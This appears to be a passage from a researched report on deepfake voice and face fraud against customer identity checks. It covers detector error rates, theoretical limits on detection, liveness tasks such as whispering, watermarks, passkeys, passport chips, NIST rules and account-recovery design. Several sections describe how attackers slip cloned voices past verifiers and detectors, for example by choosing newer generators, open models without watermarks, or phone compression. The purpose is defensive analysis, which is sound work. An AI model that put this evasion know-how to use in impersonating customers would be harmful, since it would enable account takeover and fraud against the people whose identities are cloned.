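Hong and colleagues' verifier accepted 56.2% of the clones from one system, and their detector had an equal error rate of 24.84% on unfamiliar generators. At those rates, 562 of 1,000 clones would pass the verifier and the detector would miss about 140 of those, so about 14% of the clones would get past both. This is only an illustration, not an estimate for a real system, because the two rates come from different tests with different generators.

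If the errors overlap as much as possible, every clone that the detector misses also passes the verifier, and the system accepts 24.84% of clones.

Errors can coincide because a better generator helps against both checks. It copies the speaker more closely, which raises the voiceprint score, and it may also leave fewer traces of synthesis. Suppose that half of the clones come from a good generator and half from a poor one, with these invented rates:

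| Source of clones | Pass the verifier | Missed by the detector | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good generator | 90% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Poor generator | 22.4% | 4.68% | 1.0% |
| Half from each | 56.2% | 24.84% | 20.8% |

The errors are independent within each generator and the averages match the rates above, but 20.8% of the clones get through instead of 14%. An attacker who uses only the good generator gets through 40.5% of the time. This exceeds the 24.84% maximum because that maximum applies only to the test's mixture of generators, and attackers can use a different one.

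Kinnunen and colleagues measured the correlation between verifier and detector scores. For spoofed speech, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.37 across pairs of systems. A positive correlation means clones that match the voice better also tend to score as more genuine on the detector. When the correlation is negative, the closest copies tend to be easier to detect, and two checks could stop more fakes than multiplying their error rates suggests. The correlation depended much more on the detector than on the verifier. One detector had a positive correlation with all five verifiers, and the other two had negative ones. These correlations do not directly give the share of fakes that would get through at a particular threshold, so a company has to run the same fakes through both of its checks and count how many pass both.

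Buying a second detector may add little protection, because it can fail on the same kinds of audio as the first. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) reports two detectors with equal error rates of 8% to 9% on ASVspoof 5. On speech generated or rebuilt with neural codecs, their error rates rose to between 31% and 45%, so neither would have been a good backup for the other.

Extra checks also turn away more genuine customers. If the errors are independent, the share rejected by at least one of two checks is the sum of their false rejection rates minus the product. A verifier that rejects 1% of genuine callers, combined with Hong and colleagues' detector at 24.84%, would reject 25.6%. Merging several detectors into one score can also increase false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that a combination of image detectors wrongly flagged 9.4 times as many genuine images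 as one detector alone. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

### What to do with a flagged request

In the first illustration, the detector flags 34 genuine callers for every fake it catches. Refusing them all makes sense only if stopping one fake is worth turning away 34 customers, some of whom have no other way into their accounts. Asking all 35 for one more piece of evidence, known as a step-up check, does far less harm. This check should test something other than the voice, because a clone that got past the first check might also get past another voice check.

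A company can reduce false alarms by running the detector only where an impostor could do serious harm. Ho and colleagues point out that this raises the share of attacks among the interactions the detector examines. Suppose that 20,000 of the million calls ask for a password reset or a change of contact details, and that 900 of the 1,000 synthetic calls are among them. With the same 3.3% error rates, the detector catches 870 synthetic calls and flags 630 genuine ones, so 58% of the calls it flags are synthetic. About 32,000 fewer genuine customers face an extra check, but the company no longer screens the other 100 synthetic calls, which could still be used to gather information for a later attack.

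Human review takes a lot of staff time if the detector runs on every call. At five minutes each, the 33,934 flagged calls in the first illustration would take about 2,800 hours to review, or nearly three hours for each fake among them. Running the detector only on high-risk requests cuts the total to 125 hours.

Reviewers also need better evidence than the sound of the call. If they told fakes from genuine speech as well as the players in Müller and Choong's listening game, they would reject 689 of the 967 fakes but also about 11,800 genuine callers. A reviewer can learn more by checking the account's recent history or calling the customer back on a number already on file.

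Review works only if it happens before an attacker takes over the account. Ho and colleagues measure this with a decision margin, the time between the defence's intervention and when the harmful action can be completed. An AI support agent can send a reset link within seconds, so an hour-long review would come too late unless the agent waits for the result.

The company could hold flagged resets for a day and notify the owner at every address on file. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar problem, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. In the high-risk illustration, a one-day hold would delay 630 genuine customers and give the owners of 870 accounts a chance to object. It would not delay the 30 fakes that the detector missed. Holding every high-risk request would delay those too,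 but also about 19,100 genuine customers, including people who urgently need their money.

Delays and limits matter more with an AI support agent than with human staff. A call centre slows attackers down because every call occupies an employee, while an AI support agent can handle thousands of requests at once. An automated check also has the same weakness in every conversation, so a fake that passes once may work on many accounts before anyone notices. A company can limit the damage by slowing all resets when their number rises sharply. But an outage or a forced password change can cause the same rise, and genuine customers would then wait longest just when many of them need help.

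## Must detection fall behind generation?

A company that relies on a detector is assuming that generated voices and faces will continue to contain detectable traces. Detection could fail in two ways. Detectors might keep catching up with new generators, but always a few months late, or generators might become so good that they leave no traces, making it impossible to catch up. There is good evidence for the lag, but much weaker evidence that the traces will disappear.

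### The attacker's advantages

Developers train generators to match real data. Many voice systems end with a vocoder, the component that produces the sound wave. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method that pits the vocoder against a second network, which tries to tell the vocoder's output from real speech. The second network is in effect a detector, and the vocoder learns to remove whatever traces the detector finds.

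Detectors learn from fakes that already exist, and their error rates usually rise on recordings unlike those examples. Mao and colleagues tested eight detectors against 17 generators, one pair at a time. Generators that use neural codecs or flow matching (a method that gradually turns random noise into speech) consistently got past even the best detectors, and no detector worked well against every generator. Combining results from many generators into one score hides this weakness.

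Attackers can also choose among cloning systems. *ClearMask* (2025), which describes a way to protect recordings from cloning, assumes an attacker who can try various free or commercial systems and keep the best clone. If no clone gets past a bank's detector, the attacker can wait for a newer system.

The bank then has to obtain samples from the new generator, retrain the detector, test it and deploy it. In the speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) argued that this makes companies slower than criminals. Criminals also lose little money when an attempt fails, whereas a single failure can be very expensive for a bank.

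Suppose a new generator that the current detector misses appears every 120 days, and updating the detector takes 30 days. Attackers who always use the newest generator can then evade the detector for a quarter of the time. If the update takes 90 days, they can evade it for three-quarters of the time.

This argument shows that detectors will often lag behind generators, but not that the lag will grow. A detector that copes better with unfamiliar speech needs fewer urgent updates, and Xiao and Dang's results suggest that detectors are getting better at coping with it. Worryingly, though, Wang and colleagues found that the best entries in the ASVspoof 5 contest had become alike in their core design, and they suspect that innovation is reaching a bottleneck. Similar designs also help attackers, because a clone that gets past a free detector may well get past a commercial one that works the same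 way.

### A limit on every possible detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on the performance of any detector, however well trained. The paper is about text, but the proof works for any two sources of samples.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between genuine and generated samples. Take any test that flags some samples as fake, and subtract the share of genuine samples it flags from the share of fakes it flags. The TV is the largest difference that any test could achieve. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if their samples never overlap. It follows that

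share of fakes caught ≤ share of genuine samples flagged + TV.

The limit on overall performance uses the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the virtual-camera test, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On a graph of fakes caught against genuine samples flagged, the AUROC is the area under the detector's curve. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the detector flags a share 1 − TV of genuine samples. The only area missing is a triangle whose two shorter sides are both 1 − TV, so

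AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the TV is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that flags 1% of genuine samples can then catch at most 21% of fakes. Other values give:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught while flagging 1% of genuine samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

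The mathematics is sound, but it is unclear whether better generators bring the total variation distance close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues assume they do reduce it, and support this with two small experiments. In one, larger neural networks came closer to an artificial language whose exact probabilities the researchers knew. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came closer to human writing. To make that second comparison manageable, the researchers sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This grouping can hide differences between human and generated text, so the real distance may have stayed large.

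### From text to voices and faces

The limit also applies to recordings, selfies and pictures of licences, but the assumption about better generators needs separate evidence for each of them. Sound probably gives a detector more information than text does. A typical recording contains 16,000 numbers per second, while a speaker says only a few words in that time, and a perfect fake would have to get the pattern of all those numbers right.

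A phone line removes some of that advantage. Passing genuine and fake speech through the same compression can reduce the TV between them but never increase it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that successful detection often relies on vocoder traces above 8 kHz, which phone compression discards. Losing those frequencies should matter less for detectors with a pretrained speech model, since Lopez and colleagues found that such detectors mainly use much lower frequencies.

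Test results can also show how far fakes are from being indistinguishable from genuine samples. A detector with an equal error rate of *e* catches a share 1 − *e* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *e* of genuine samples, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two must be at least 1 − 2*e*. The best entry in ASVspoof 5 had an equal error rate of 2.6%, so the TV for that contest's recordings was at least about 0.95. The commercial detector ARCAS 290M had an equal error rate of 11% on clips from social media, so the TV there was at least 0.78. Some of that distance may come from incidental differences between the genuine and fake files that would not be present in calls to a real support line. But these results give no sign that the fakes had become nearly indistinguishable from genuine speech.

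Genuine speech can also become more like generated speech. Wang and colleagues found that neural codecs leave traces on genuine speech that resemble those left by generators. If more phones and headsets use these codecs, the two will be harder for detectors to separate, even if generators stop improving.

### More speech, more evidence

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply that a detector rarely has to judge a single sample. Several samples from the same source make detection easier, because small differences between human and generated text add up.

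Suppose a faint trace appears in 60% of fake speech segments and 40% of genuine ones, and the detector has no other evidence. The total variation distance (TV) for one segment is 0.2, and a detector that relies on one segment is wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over 25 independent segments is wrong about 15% of the time, and a vote over 101 segments is wrong about 2% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the distance means collecting about four times as much speech.

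In one experiment, a simple text detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages instead of one. If the detector's scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 81%, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have made the task easier.

Segments of a phone call are not independent, because they share a voice, a line and a generator. If the generator imitates that voice very well, another minute of audio may add little evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related samples and find that more of them are needed. An attacker can also keep the call short. A voiceprint system that uses only the phrase "my voice is my password" gives the detector a few seconds of audio, and a photo of a licence is a single sample. The argument works better for a bank that compares many calls, because a gang that uses one generator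 on hundreds of accounts supplies hundreds of samples, although the bank still has to work out which calls came from the same gang.

### What a live call demands of an attacker

Someone posting a fake video of a politician can spend weeks on it and publish the best of a hundred attempts. But an attacker on a support line has to answer at once, through a channel the company chose, and gets only a few attempts if the company limits them. The company can also make a request the attacker did not expect, as active liveness checks do with faces.

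Researchers have paid little attention to detecting deepfakes on live calls. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 71% were about video of public figures. Another 28.5% were about audio, but almost all of those used recordings made in advance, and none of the 389 focused on real-time deepfakes. Raza concludes that misdirected research now holds back defences more than any limit on what detectors can do. Some real-time research exists, and Raza acknowledges that the keyword search found few papers from security conferences. The count also can't show that more effort would have produced good detectors, but it suggests that poor results on calls are partly due to neglect.

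A live call also provides evidence besides the sound. *SENTRY* (2026) describes a detector that sits in the path of an internet call and can log the call, challenge the caller or cut the connection. The paper criticises existing tools for ignoring network signals, such as irregular timing between data packets. A bad connection can cause the same irregularities, so this would be weak evidence by itself. Even so, the mathematical limit applies to everything the detector receives, and extra information can increase the TV but never reduce it.

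Defenders also find it hard to work in real time. The detectors that perform best on unfamiliar speech use large models, which are difficult to run quickly on a phone. This is a bigger problem for apps that protect people from scam calls than for banks, which can run the models on their own servers.

### Asking the caller to whisper

In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company could expose a cloned voice by asking the caller to do something unusual, such as read a random sentence in a whisper or with a hand cupped over the mouth. Most people can do this easily, but software that turns an attacker's voice into the customer's has to do it live and may have been trained only on normal speech.

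The researchers recorded 100 people doing 20 such tasks and used a voice converter called FreeVC to make 1.6 million fakes. Software scored each recording on whether the speaker had done the task, how many of the words survived, and how natural the speech sounded. These are some of the results:

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 56% |
| Speaking over instrumental music | 98% |
| Cupping the mouth | 97% |
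| Reading foreign words | 97% |
| Whispering | 92% |
| Imitating another accent | 57% |
| Clapping while speaking | 51% |

The ten best tasks averaged 88.7%. In terms of the mathematical limit, a good task increases the distance between genuine and fake speech by requiring sounds that the generator makes badly.

The tasks also helped human listeners. On a harder set of recordings, half of them fake, people were right 52.2% of the time about ordinary speech and between 58.5% and 90.2% of the time with the ten best tasks. When software could overrule less confident listeners, overall accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 87.7% for the software alone. The combined figures are less convincing than the rest because one of them is hard to explain. The combined method was right 88.4% of the time about ordinary speech, better than with six of the ten tasks, although the software had done little better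 than guessing on ordinary speech in the full dataset.

An accuracy of 87.7% means about one mistake in eight, so a company could not give every caller this task. It might make sense when a detector has already flagged a caller who wants a password reset. The task takes about six seconds, and most volunteers said they were willing to do it. But paid volunteers are more patient than locked-out customers, and even they did the task properly only about 86% of the time. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that callers with a speech impediment may do worse. The most effective task used a second device to play the music, and a customer who has just lost her phone may not have one.

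The test also doesn't check who is speaking. Mittal and colleagues left identity out of their score so that the method would work without a stored voiceprint. An impostor who switched off the converter and whispered in their own voice could therefore pass. A company that uses voiceprints would have to check the answer against the customer's voiceprint separately, and its software may not recognise a customer who is whispering.

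### How long does a task last?

New generators can make these tasks useless. D-CAPTCHA, an earlier system, used nine tasks that its designers had tested against an older voice converter. When Mittal and colleagues tested the tasks against the newer FreeVC, six no longer worked.

FreeVC is now old. Mittal and colleagues tested three research converters and no commercial products, and they left out text-to-speech systems because these handled emotion and rhythm poorly at the time. That reason no longer holds. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) describes clones with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing, and the Qwen3-TTS models are fast enough for a live call. The ten tasks probably work less well today than in the experiment, but nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 generators.

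Mittal and colleagues are confident that some task will always defeat the generators, because generators do not simulate the physics of the human voice. Their own results make this doubtful. They attribute FreeVC's trouble with high-pitched speech to a lack of such speech in its training data, which a developer can fix by adding recordings. Likewise, a generator trained on enough recordings of people speaking through a cupped hand does not need to simulate how the hand changes the sound.

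A company can change the task it asks callers to perform much faster than a developer can train a new generator, which gives the defender an advantage it usually lacks. The advantage is only partial, because the company also needs software that recognises whether the caller has done the new task, and someone has to test each task against current generators.

### Watermarks and open models

Companies that sell generated voices could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a pattern that people can't hear but software can find. This would keep the total variation distance, a measure of the statistical difference between real and generated speech, high. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their limit on detection largely doesn't apply to watermarked output, and cite a text watermark that caught 99.8% of generated passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones.

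Watermarks are easier to damage than that figure suggests. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked text, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Speech has no exact equivalent of paraphrasing, but compression can do similar harm. Raza notes that messaging platforms damage watermarks when they re-encode files. Phone networks also re-encode speech, so a voice watermark would have to survive an ordinary call to be useful to a bank.

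Open models are the bigger gap in watermarking. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that watermarking prevents misuse only if all the major generators do it, since attackers can otherwise choose one that doesn't. Anyone can download a good voice-cloning model, and a person who runs it on their own computer can usually remove any watermarking step. If 40% of cloned calls came from services that add watermarks, and 90% of those watermarks survived the call, the bank would catch 36% of the clones, with very few false alarms. That is useful for an inexpensive check, but the share would fall as attackers switched to open models.

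A bank should treat a watermark as strong evidence that speech is synthetic, but infer nothing from a missing one. Synthetic speech doesn't prove fraud, because some customers who cannot speak use a speech synthesiser.

### Who expects what

Lyu, a computer scientist who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, is pessimistic about people's ability to spot fakes. He says that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold" and that people will soon face deepfakes that react in real time. The claim about voice cloning is a little strong, since players in Müller and Choong's listening game still caught most of the fakes. Lyu expects defences to depend on cryptographically signed media and on forensic detection software, including a tool from his own laboratory.

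Barr is pessimistic about detection keeping up with generation, but he still wants banks to use AI-based facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioural checks, and customers to accept "a little friction". He also wants to make attacks more expensive through law enforcement and the sharing of fraud data. This approach is sensible because a detector that misses some fakes can still make fraud unprofitable. In one of his examples, a Ferrari executive received a call from a convincing clone of the chief executive and exposed it without a detector, by asking a personal question that only the real man could answer.

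Companies that sell detectors need customers to believe that deepfakes are a serious threat and that software can stop them. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports claims by the vendor Pindrop that attacks are outpacing defences and that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Pindrop also found only 10% of security teams had defences built to stop deepfakes. These figures measure worry and spending, so they can't show whether detectors are falling behind.

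Vendors' optimism deserves the same caution. Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection* describes a service that is supposed to detect synthetic audio "reliably" and at scale, although customers' laboratory trials will begin only in early 2027. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, reports a $25 million funding round for the voice company Modulate and a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. Some vendors have moved towards checking live conversations, where defenders have more advantages. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop now offer continuous checks during conversations.

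Wang and colleagues report that current detectors overfit to particular datasets. Their finding is more credible because their team includes employees of Pindrop and Microsoft, and it does not help to sell detectors.

### What would settle the argument

A good way to measure the lag would be to freeze a detector, wait six months, and then test it on generators released in the meantime, using real phone lines and a threshold fixed in advance. If the test were repeated each year with a newly frozen detector, rising error rates would be strong evidence that detection is falling further behind, while stable or falling rates would suggest that it is not.

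To find out whether the traces are disappearing, researchers would retrain the detector on plenty of speech from the new generators. If it then caught the fakes, the traces were still there and the detector had only lacked training on them. If ample training and long recordings no longer helped, genuine and generated speech would probably be very similar. So far, training helps a lot, as Xiao and Dang's results on the Codecfake collection showed, though some of that gain may come from incidental features of those files.

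For tasks such as whispering, the key measure is how long each one keeps working. A task that lasts a year gives a company time to prepare the next one, but one that fails within weeks of a new generator's release hardly justifies the inconvenience to customers. Barr's approach also requires measuring the attacker's costs. If taking over an account with a cloned voice costs more than the account is worth, detection is working even though some clones get through.

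## Which checks still work when voice, face and document can all be generated?

A company can check that a customer has a secret key instead of judging their face, voice or documents. The key is a long random number stored in a phone, a hardware security key or a passport chip, and a better voice or face generator does not help an attacker find it. But people usually need account recovery because they have lost the device that held the key, and many companies then go back to checking faces and documents.

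### A passkey login, step by step

A passkey is a pair of related keys that a phone, a computer or a small USB device creates for one account on one website. The customer keeps the private key, and the website keeps the public key. Only a device with the private key can produce valid digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

A login has four steps:

1. The website sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
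2. The browser adds the address of the website it is connected to and passes both to the customer's device.
3. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, and the device signs the challenge and the address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Small numbers can show how a signature works. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the challenge is 4. The device raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The website raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the challenge. If an attacker recorded the 16 and sent it at the next login, when the challenge was 5, the website would get 4 again and refuse the login. Anyone could work out a private key this short, but real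 keys are far too long for that, and most passkeys use a different formula.

The address in step 2 protects customers from fake websites. A fake bank page can fetch a real challenge from the bank and pass it to the customer's browser, but the browser will report the fake page's address. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the device won't use a key for any site other than the one recorded when the key was created. The customer doesn't have to notice anything wrong. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* counts this as phishing resistance, but not codes that a person types in, because a fake site can relay them to the real one.

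Passkeys are based on W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) standard, whose third version came out in August. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, this version mostly standardizes what browsers have done since 2024, including letting a company use one passkey across several of its domains. This is convenient, but an attacker who took over one of those domains could ask for the passkey there.

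FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 5 billion passkeys are in use and that 75% of the 11,000 adults surveyed in ten countries had enabled one on at least some accounts. The survey covered only people who regularly log in online, and the alliance exists partly to promote passkeys. The report also found that passwords remain widely used alongside passkeys, and a passkey adds little security to an account that still accepts a password alone.

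### What does help an attacker

A perfect copy of a customer's face contains no information about her private key. An attacker would still have to guess the key, and a better fake doesn't improve the odds. A mathematical breakthrough or a large quantum computer could threaten the signatures themselves, but that is a different problem from deepfakes.

The phone may still use a face to unlock the passkey, but it checks the face on the device, so an attacker needs both the phone and a fake that its sensor accepts. NIST prefers comparison on the device because an attack on a central system could affect far more people.

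The simplest way around a passkey is to steal the device that holds it, especially if the thief has watched the owner type the PIN. Many passkeys also synchronise through a cloud account so that customers can recover them on a new phone, but someone who takes over that account may be able to copy every passkey in it. NIST lists this among the threats to login keys and does not allow synchronised passkeys at its highest security level.

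Malware can bypass the key by stealing a session that is already logged in. After a login, the website gives the browser a temporary secret, usually a cookie, so the customer doesn't have to sign in again for every page. An attacker whose malware copies the cookie can often use the account until the session ends. NIST describes an emerging technique that ties the session to the device with another key, which should make stolen cookies much less useful.

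Attackers can also get the account owner to let them in. In an "authentication fatigue" attack, they send one approval request after another until the owner accepts one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts methods where people compare two codes and tap "approve", and instead requires them to transfer the code from one device to the other. Even that fails if a caller claiming to be from the bank talks the owner through it. NIST warns that an attacker could also trick the owner into linking the attacker's device to the account, which would give the attacker a valid key.

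The same caller could ask the customer to log in and send the money herself. Her passkey would produce a genuine signature, so checking it would not reveal the fraud. Passkeys therefore do little against bank-helpdesk fraud like that in the Dutch cases. A cloned voice may make such a caller more convincing, and threats also work.

### Reading the chip in a passport

Modern passports and many national identity cards contain a chip that a phone can read at close range. The verification app first photographs the document's machine-readable lines and uses the document number, birth date and expiry date to work out an access code. Requiring this code keeps strangers from reading a closed passport through somebody's bag.

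The chip then sends the holder's details and portrait as separate files, with a signed list of hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the hash. The company recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. It then checks the signature on the list and follows a chain of certificates back to the country that issued the passport. If a forger swaps the portrait, its hash no longer matches the list, and the forger cannot sign a new list because only the issuer has the private key. The printed check digits lack this protection because anyone can calculate them.

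A copied chip can also carry a valid signature, because someone who has read a passport could copy all its files to another chip. The second test detects such copies by using a private key that the original chip never releases. The company sends a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the company checks the answer with the matching public key, which is among the signed files. A passkey login works in the same way. (Some passports use a key exchange instead of a signature.) A copy lacks the private key, so it fails. The international passport standard makes this test optional, and some passports support only the first test.

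As with liveness checks, the company should check both answers on its own server and not rely on a result from the phone.

Chip reading would have made the ABN AMRO fraud much harder, because the people who answered the flat advertisement had sent copies of their identity documents, and copies have no chip. Chip reading would have helped less in Hong Kong, where the gangs had real cards and the bank needed to know which cards their owners had reported lost. The Rotterdam gang's card-reading trick might also work with passports.

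A genuine chip also doesn't show who is holding the passport. Companies usually compare a selfie with the portrait stored on the chip. An attacker can't substitute a different portrait, but a thief with a stolen passport can still try to match it with a generated face. The liveness check therefore matters as much as before.

Attackers could also use generators before a passport is issued. Some countries let applicants supply their own photo, and a picture that blends two people's faces may look enough like each of them to pass for either. If the passport office accepts it, the government will sign a portrait that also matches the wrong person, and every later signature check will succeed. The issuer needs to take the photo itself or examine submitted photos carefully, because the signature confirms only that the portrait is the one the issuer accepted.

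NIST gives its highest rating, "superior", to evidence that carries an issuer's digital signature and comes from an enrolment where staff confirmed that the person existed. One such document is enough for its middle level of identity checking. If the company cannot verify the signature, it may examine the document by camera, but must treat it as weaker evidence and ask for a second document. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the signature check by claiming that the chip was broken.

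### Driving licences and identity wallets

American driving licences generally have no such chip, so the customer in the lost-phone example could not have used hers this way. A mobile driving licence, a digital version in a phone app, can provide the same two proofs. The licensing authority signs the details, and the phone uses its own private key to show that nobody has copied them from another phone. The owner can also share only what is needed, such as being over 18, without giving an address.

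About twenty US states and territories issued mobile driving licences by late 2025, and airport security was one of the main uses, so a company with customers across the country still needs another way to verify identity. EU law gives governments until about 2030 to offer mobile licences, which are due to become part of the European digital identity wallet.

The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app for proving who you are and showing documents from public registers. EU countries were supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on certification requirements,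 and Latvia was still preparing its rules and procurement.

Some countries are moving faster. Romania has launched an app called ROWallet (Liang, 2026, *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*). But the certification rules are unfinished, so a national app is not yet a wallet that every company in the EU must recognise. EU law will require banks, telecom companies and others to accept certified wallets by the end of 2027, and very large online platforms such as Instagram will also have to accept them.

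Using a wallet will be voluntary, which is good for people who don't want one or have no smartphone. But companies must therefore keep another way to verify identity, and an attacker can ask to use that instead.

Checking the issuer's signature makes deepfakes irrelevant when someone presents a digital wallet. Deepfakes still matter when someone first gets the wallet, if the issuer enrols people with a remote face check, and when they lose the phone it was on. The interviewee in Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* is therefore only partly right that checking signatures makes the deepfake question "irrelevant".

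### Codes, callbacks and delays

Companies that cannot use keys can still use checks that don't depend on appearance. The most common is a one-time code sent to a phone or mailbox. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offered, would probably have blocked the Instagram thefts.

Guessing a code is hard if the organisation limits attempts. NIST requires at least six digits and allows no more than 100 consecutive failures before the organisation disables the method, which gives an attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit code. Attackers are more likely to succeed by getting the owner to read the code aloud, or by persuading a mobile operator to move the owner's number to the attacker's SIM card. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them must tell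 customers about the risk, offer an alternative and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them.

NIST also forbids sending login codes by email but allows it for recovery codes. That is reasonable for people who have lost their other ways into an account, though it gives thieves a reason to target old, poorly protected mailboxes.

Calling the customer back on a number already on file is a good defence against a cloned voice, because the call goes to the customer's phone rather than the attacker's. The company should first check whether the number has recently moved to a new SIM. The method is least useful to a customer who has just lost that phone and is waiting for a replacement SIM.

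A waiting period before an account reset gives the owner time to see a warning and object. Suppose that each day, half of the owners who have not yet seen the warning see it. Then 50% would still not know about the request after one day, 12.5% after three days and 0.8% after a week. These numbers are invented, and someone in hospital for a month would not fit the pattern, but they show why a warning that arrives after the reset is much weaker than one that arrives several days before it. The warning must also go to the old contact details, not just to an address added during the request.

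In-person checks take away many of the attacker's advantages. Staff can inspect the physical document and check whether the applicant is wearing a mask. An impostor has to travel, can visit only a few branches a day and risks arrest. Someone who resembles the customer may still succeed with a good forgery, and an employee may take a bribe. NIST requires controls against staff who collude with applicants.

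### When the customer has lost the key

Suppose 5% of a company's million customers lose their main device each year, so 50,000 people need help. If everyone had registered a second key, and people lost the two independently at the same rate, only 2,500 would lose both in a year. Fires, burglaries and stolen bags would raise that number because both can be lost at once, but most customers who lost their main device would still not need account recovery.

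A second key does much less to stop attackers, because they can falsely claim to have lost both. If the company offers a selfie check to the 2,500 people who have lost both keys, an attacker can use that weaker check to target any of the million customers' accounts.

These are the main ways back in:

| Method | What an impostor needs | Cost | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second passkey | The spare device and a way to unlock it | Perhaps $30 for a security key, or nothing for people with a second device | People with one device, or who did not set it up in time |
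| Recovery code on paper | The paper | Almost nothing | People who lose the paper |
| Recovery contact | To deceive or recruit the contact | A little of the contact's time | People with nobody they trust |
| Delay with notice | An owner who misses the warning | Days without the account | People who urgently need their money or messages |
| Branch visit | A convincing document and the nerve to use it, or an insider | Staff, premises and travel | People who live far away or cannot travel |
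| Repeated selfie and document check | A fake that passes | Little per customer | People whose documents have expired or whom the software rejects |

An attacker who has cloned a customer's voice could call the customer's recovery contact, such as a brother, and ask for the code. The listening experiments suggest that the contact might well be fooled. Contacts should call the customer back on a known number or meet the customer before passing anything on.

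Requiring more than one contact to approve a recovery makes it harder to attack. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three contacts 30% of the time, independently. If any one of them can approve the recovery, the attacker succeeds 66% of the time. If two of the three must approve, that falls to 22%. Adding contacts makes recovery easier for the customer, but it also helps the attacker if a single approval is enough. Customers also need an easy way to review their contacts, because someone leaving an abusive partner may have named that partner years ago. NIST recommends an annual reminder.

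Most accounts are probably best served by a second passkey and a recovery code on paper, with a slower recovery route for people who have neither. On that route, passing a selfie check should start a waiting period, with notice sent to the addresses already on file, before access is restored. An attacker whose fake passed the check would then succeed only if the owner missed the warning. A bank can offer a branch visit to people who can't wait. Social networks have no branches, but they could pay a post office or similar partner to check documents.

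Customers with more to lose should also be able to turn off the weaker recovery routes. Someone with a valuable username might accept the risk of losing the account permanently to ensure that no selfie can unlock it. Companies shouldn't force that choice on everyone, because far more people lose phones than attract a skilled impostor. Support agents must not be able to change the setting.

### What NIST's final rules require

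NIST published the fourth revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025. The rules apply to US federal agencies, but private companies can seek certification against them. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, has turned the requirements into criteria that assessors can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

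The rules differ between login and identity checks:

| Measure | At login | In a remote identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing voices | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Liveness check for faces | Required | Required |
| Under 7% of spoofing attempts succeed | Recommended | Required |
| Checking that images come from a real camera | Recommended | Required |

NIST bans voice comparison outright, but the companion volume on identity checks still lists voiceprints among the biometrics a company might compare. This inconsistency has little practical effect for most people, because passports and licences don't contain voiceprints. Still, a company that wanted to use voices for account recovery could claim that the ban covers only logins, so NIST should close the gap.

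NIST allows other biometrics at login only together with a physical device, and the customer must always have an alternative. Staff who check people by video have to ask for something unexpected, such as moving an object between the face and the camera. Security questions, such as the name of a first pet, cannot be used to verify identity, though a company may still use them to look for fraud.

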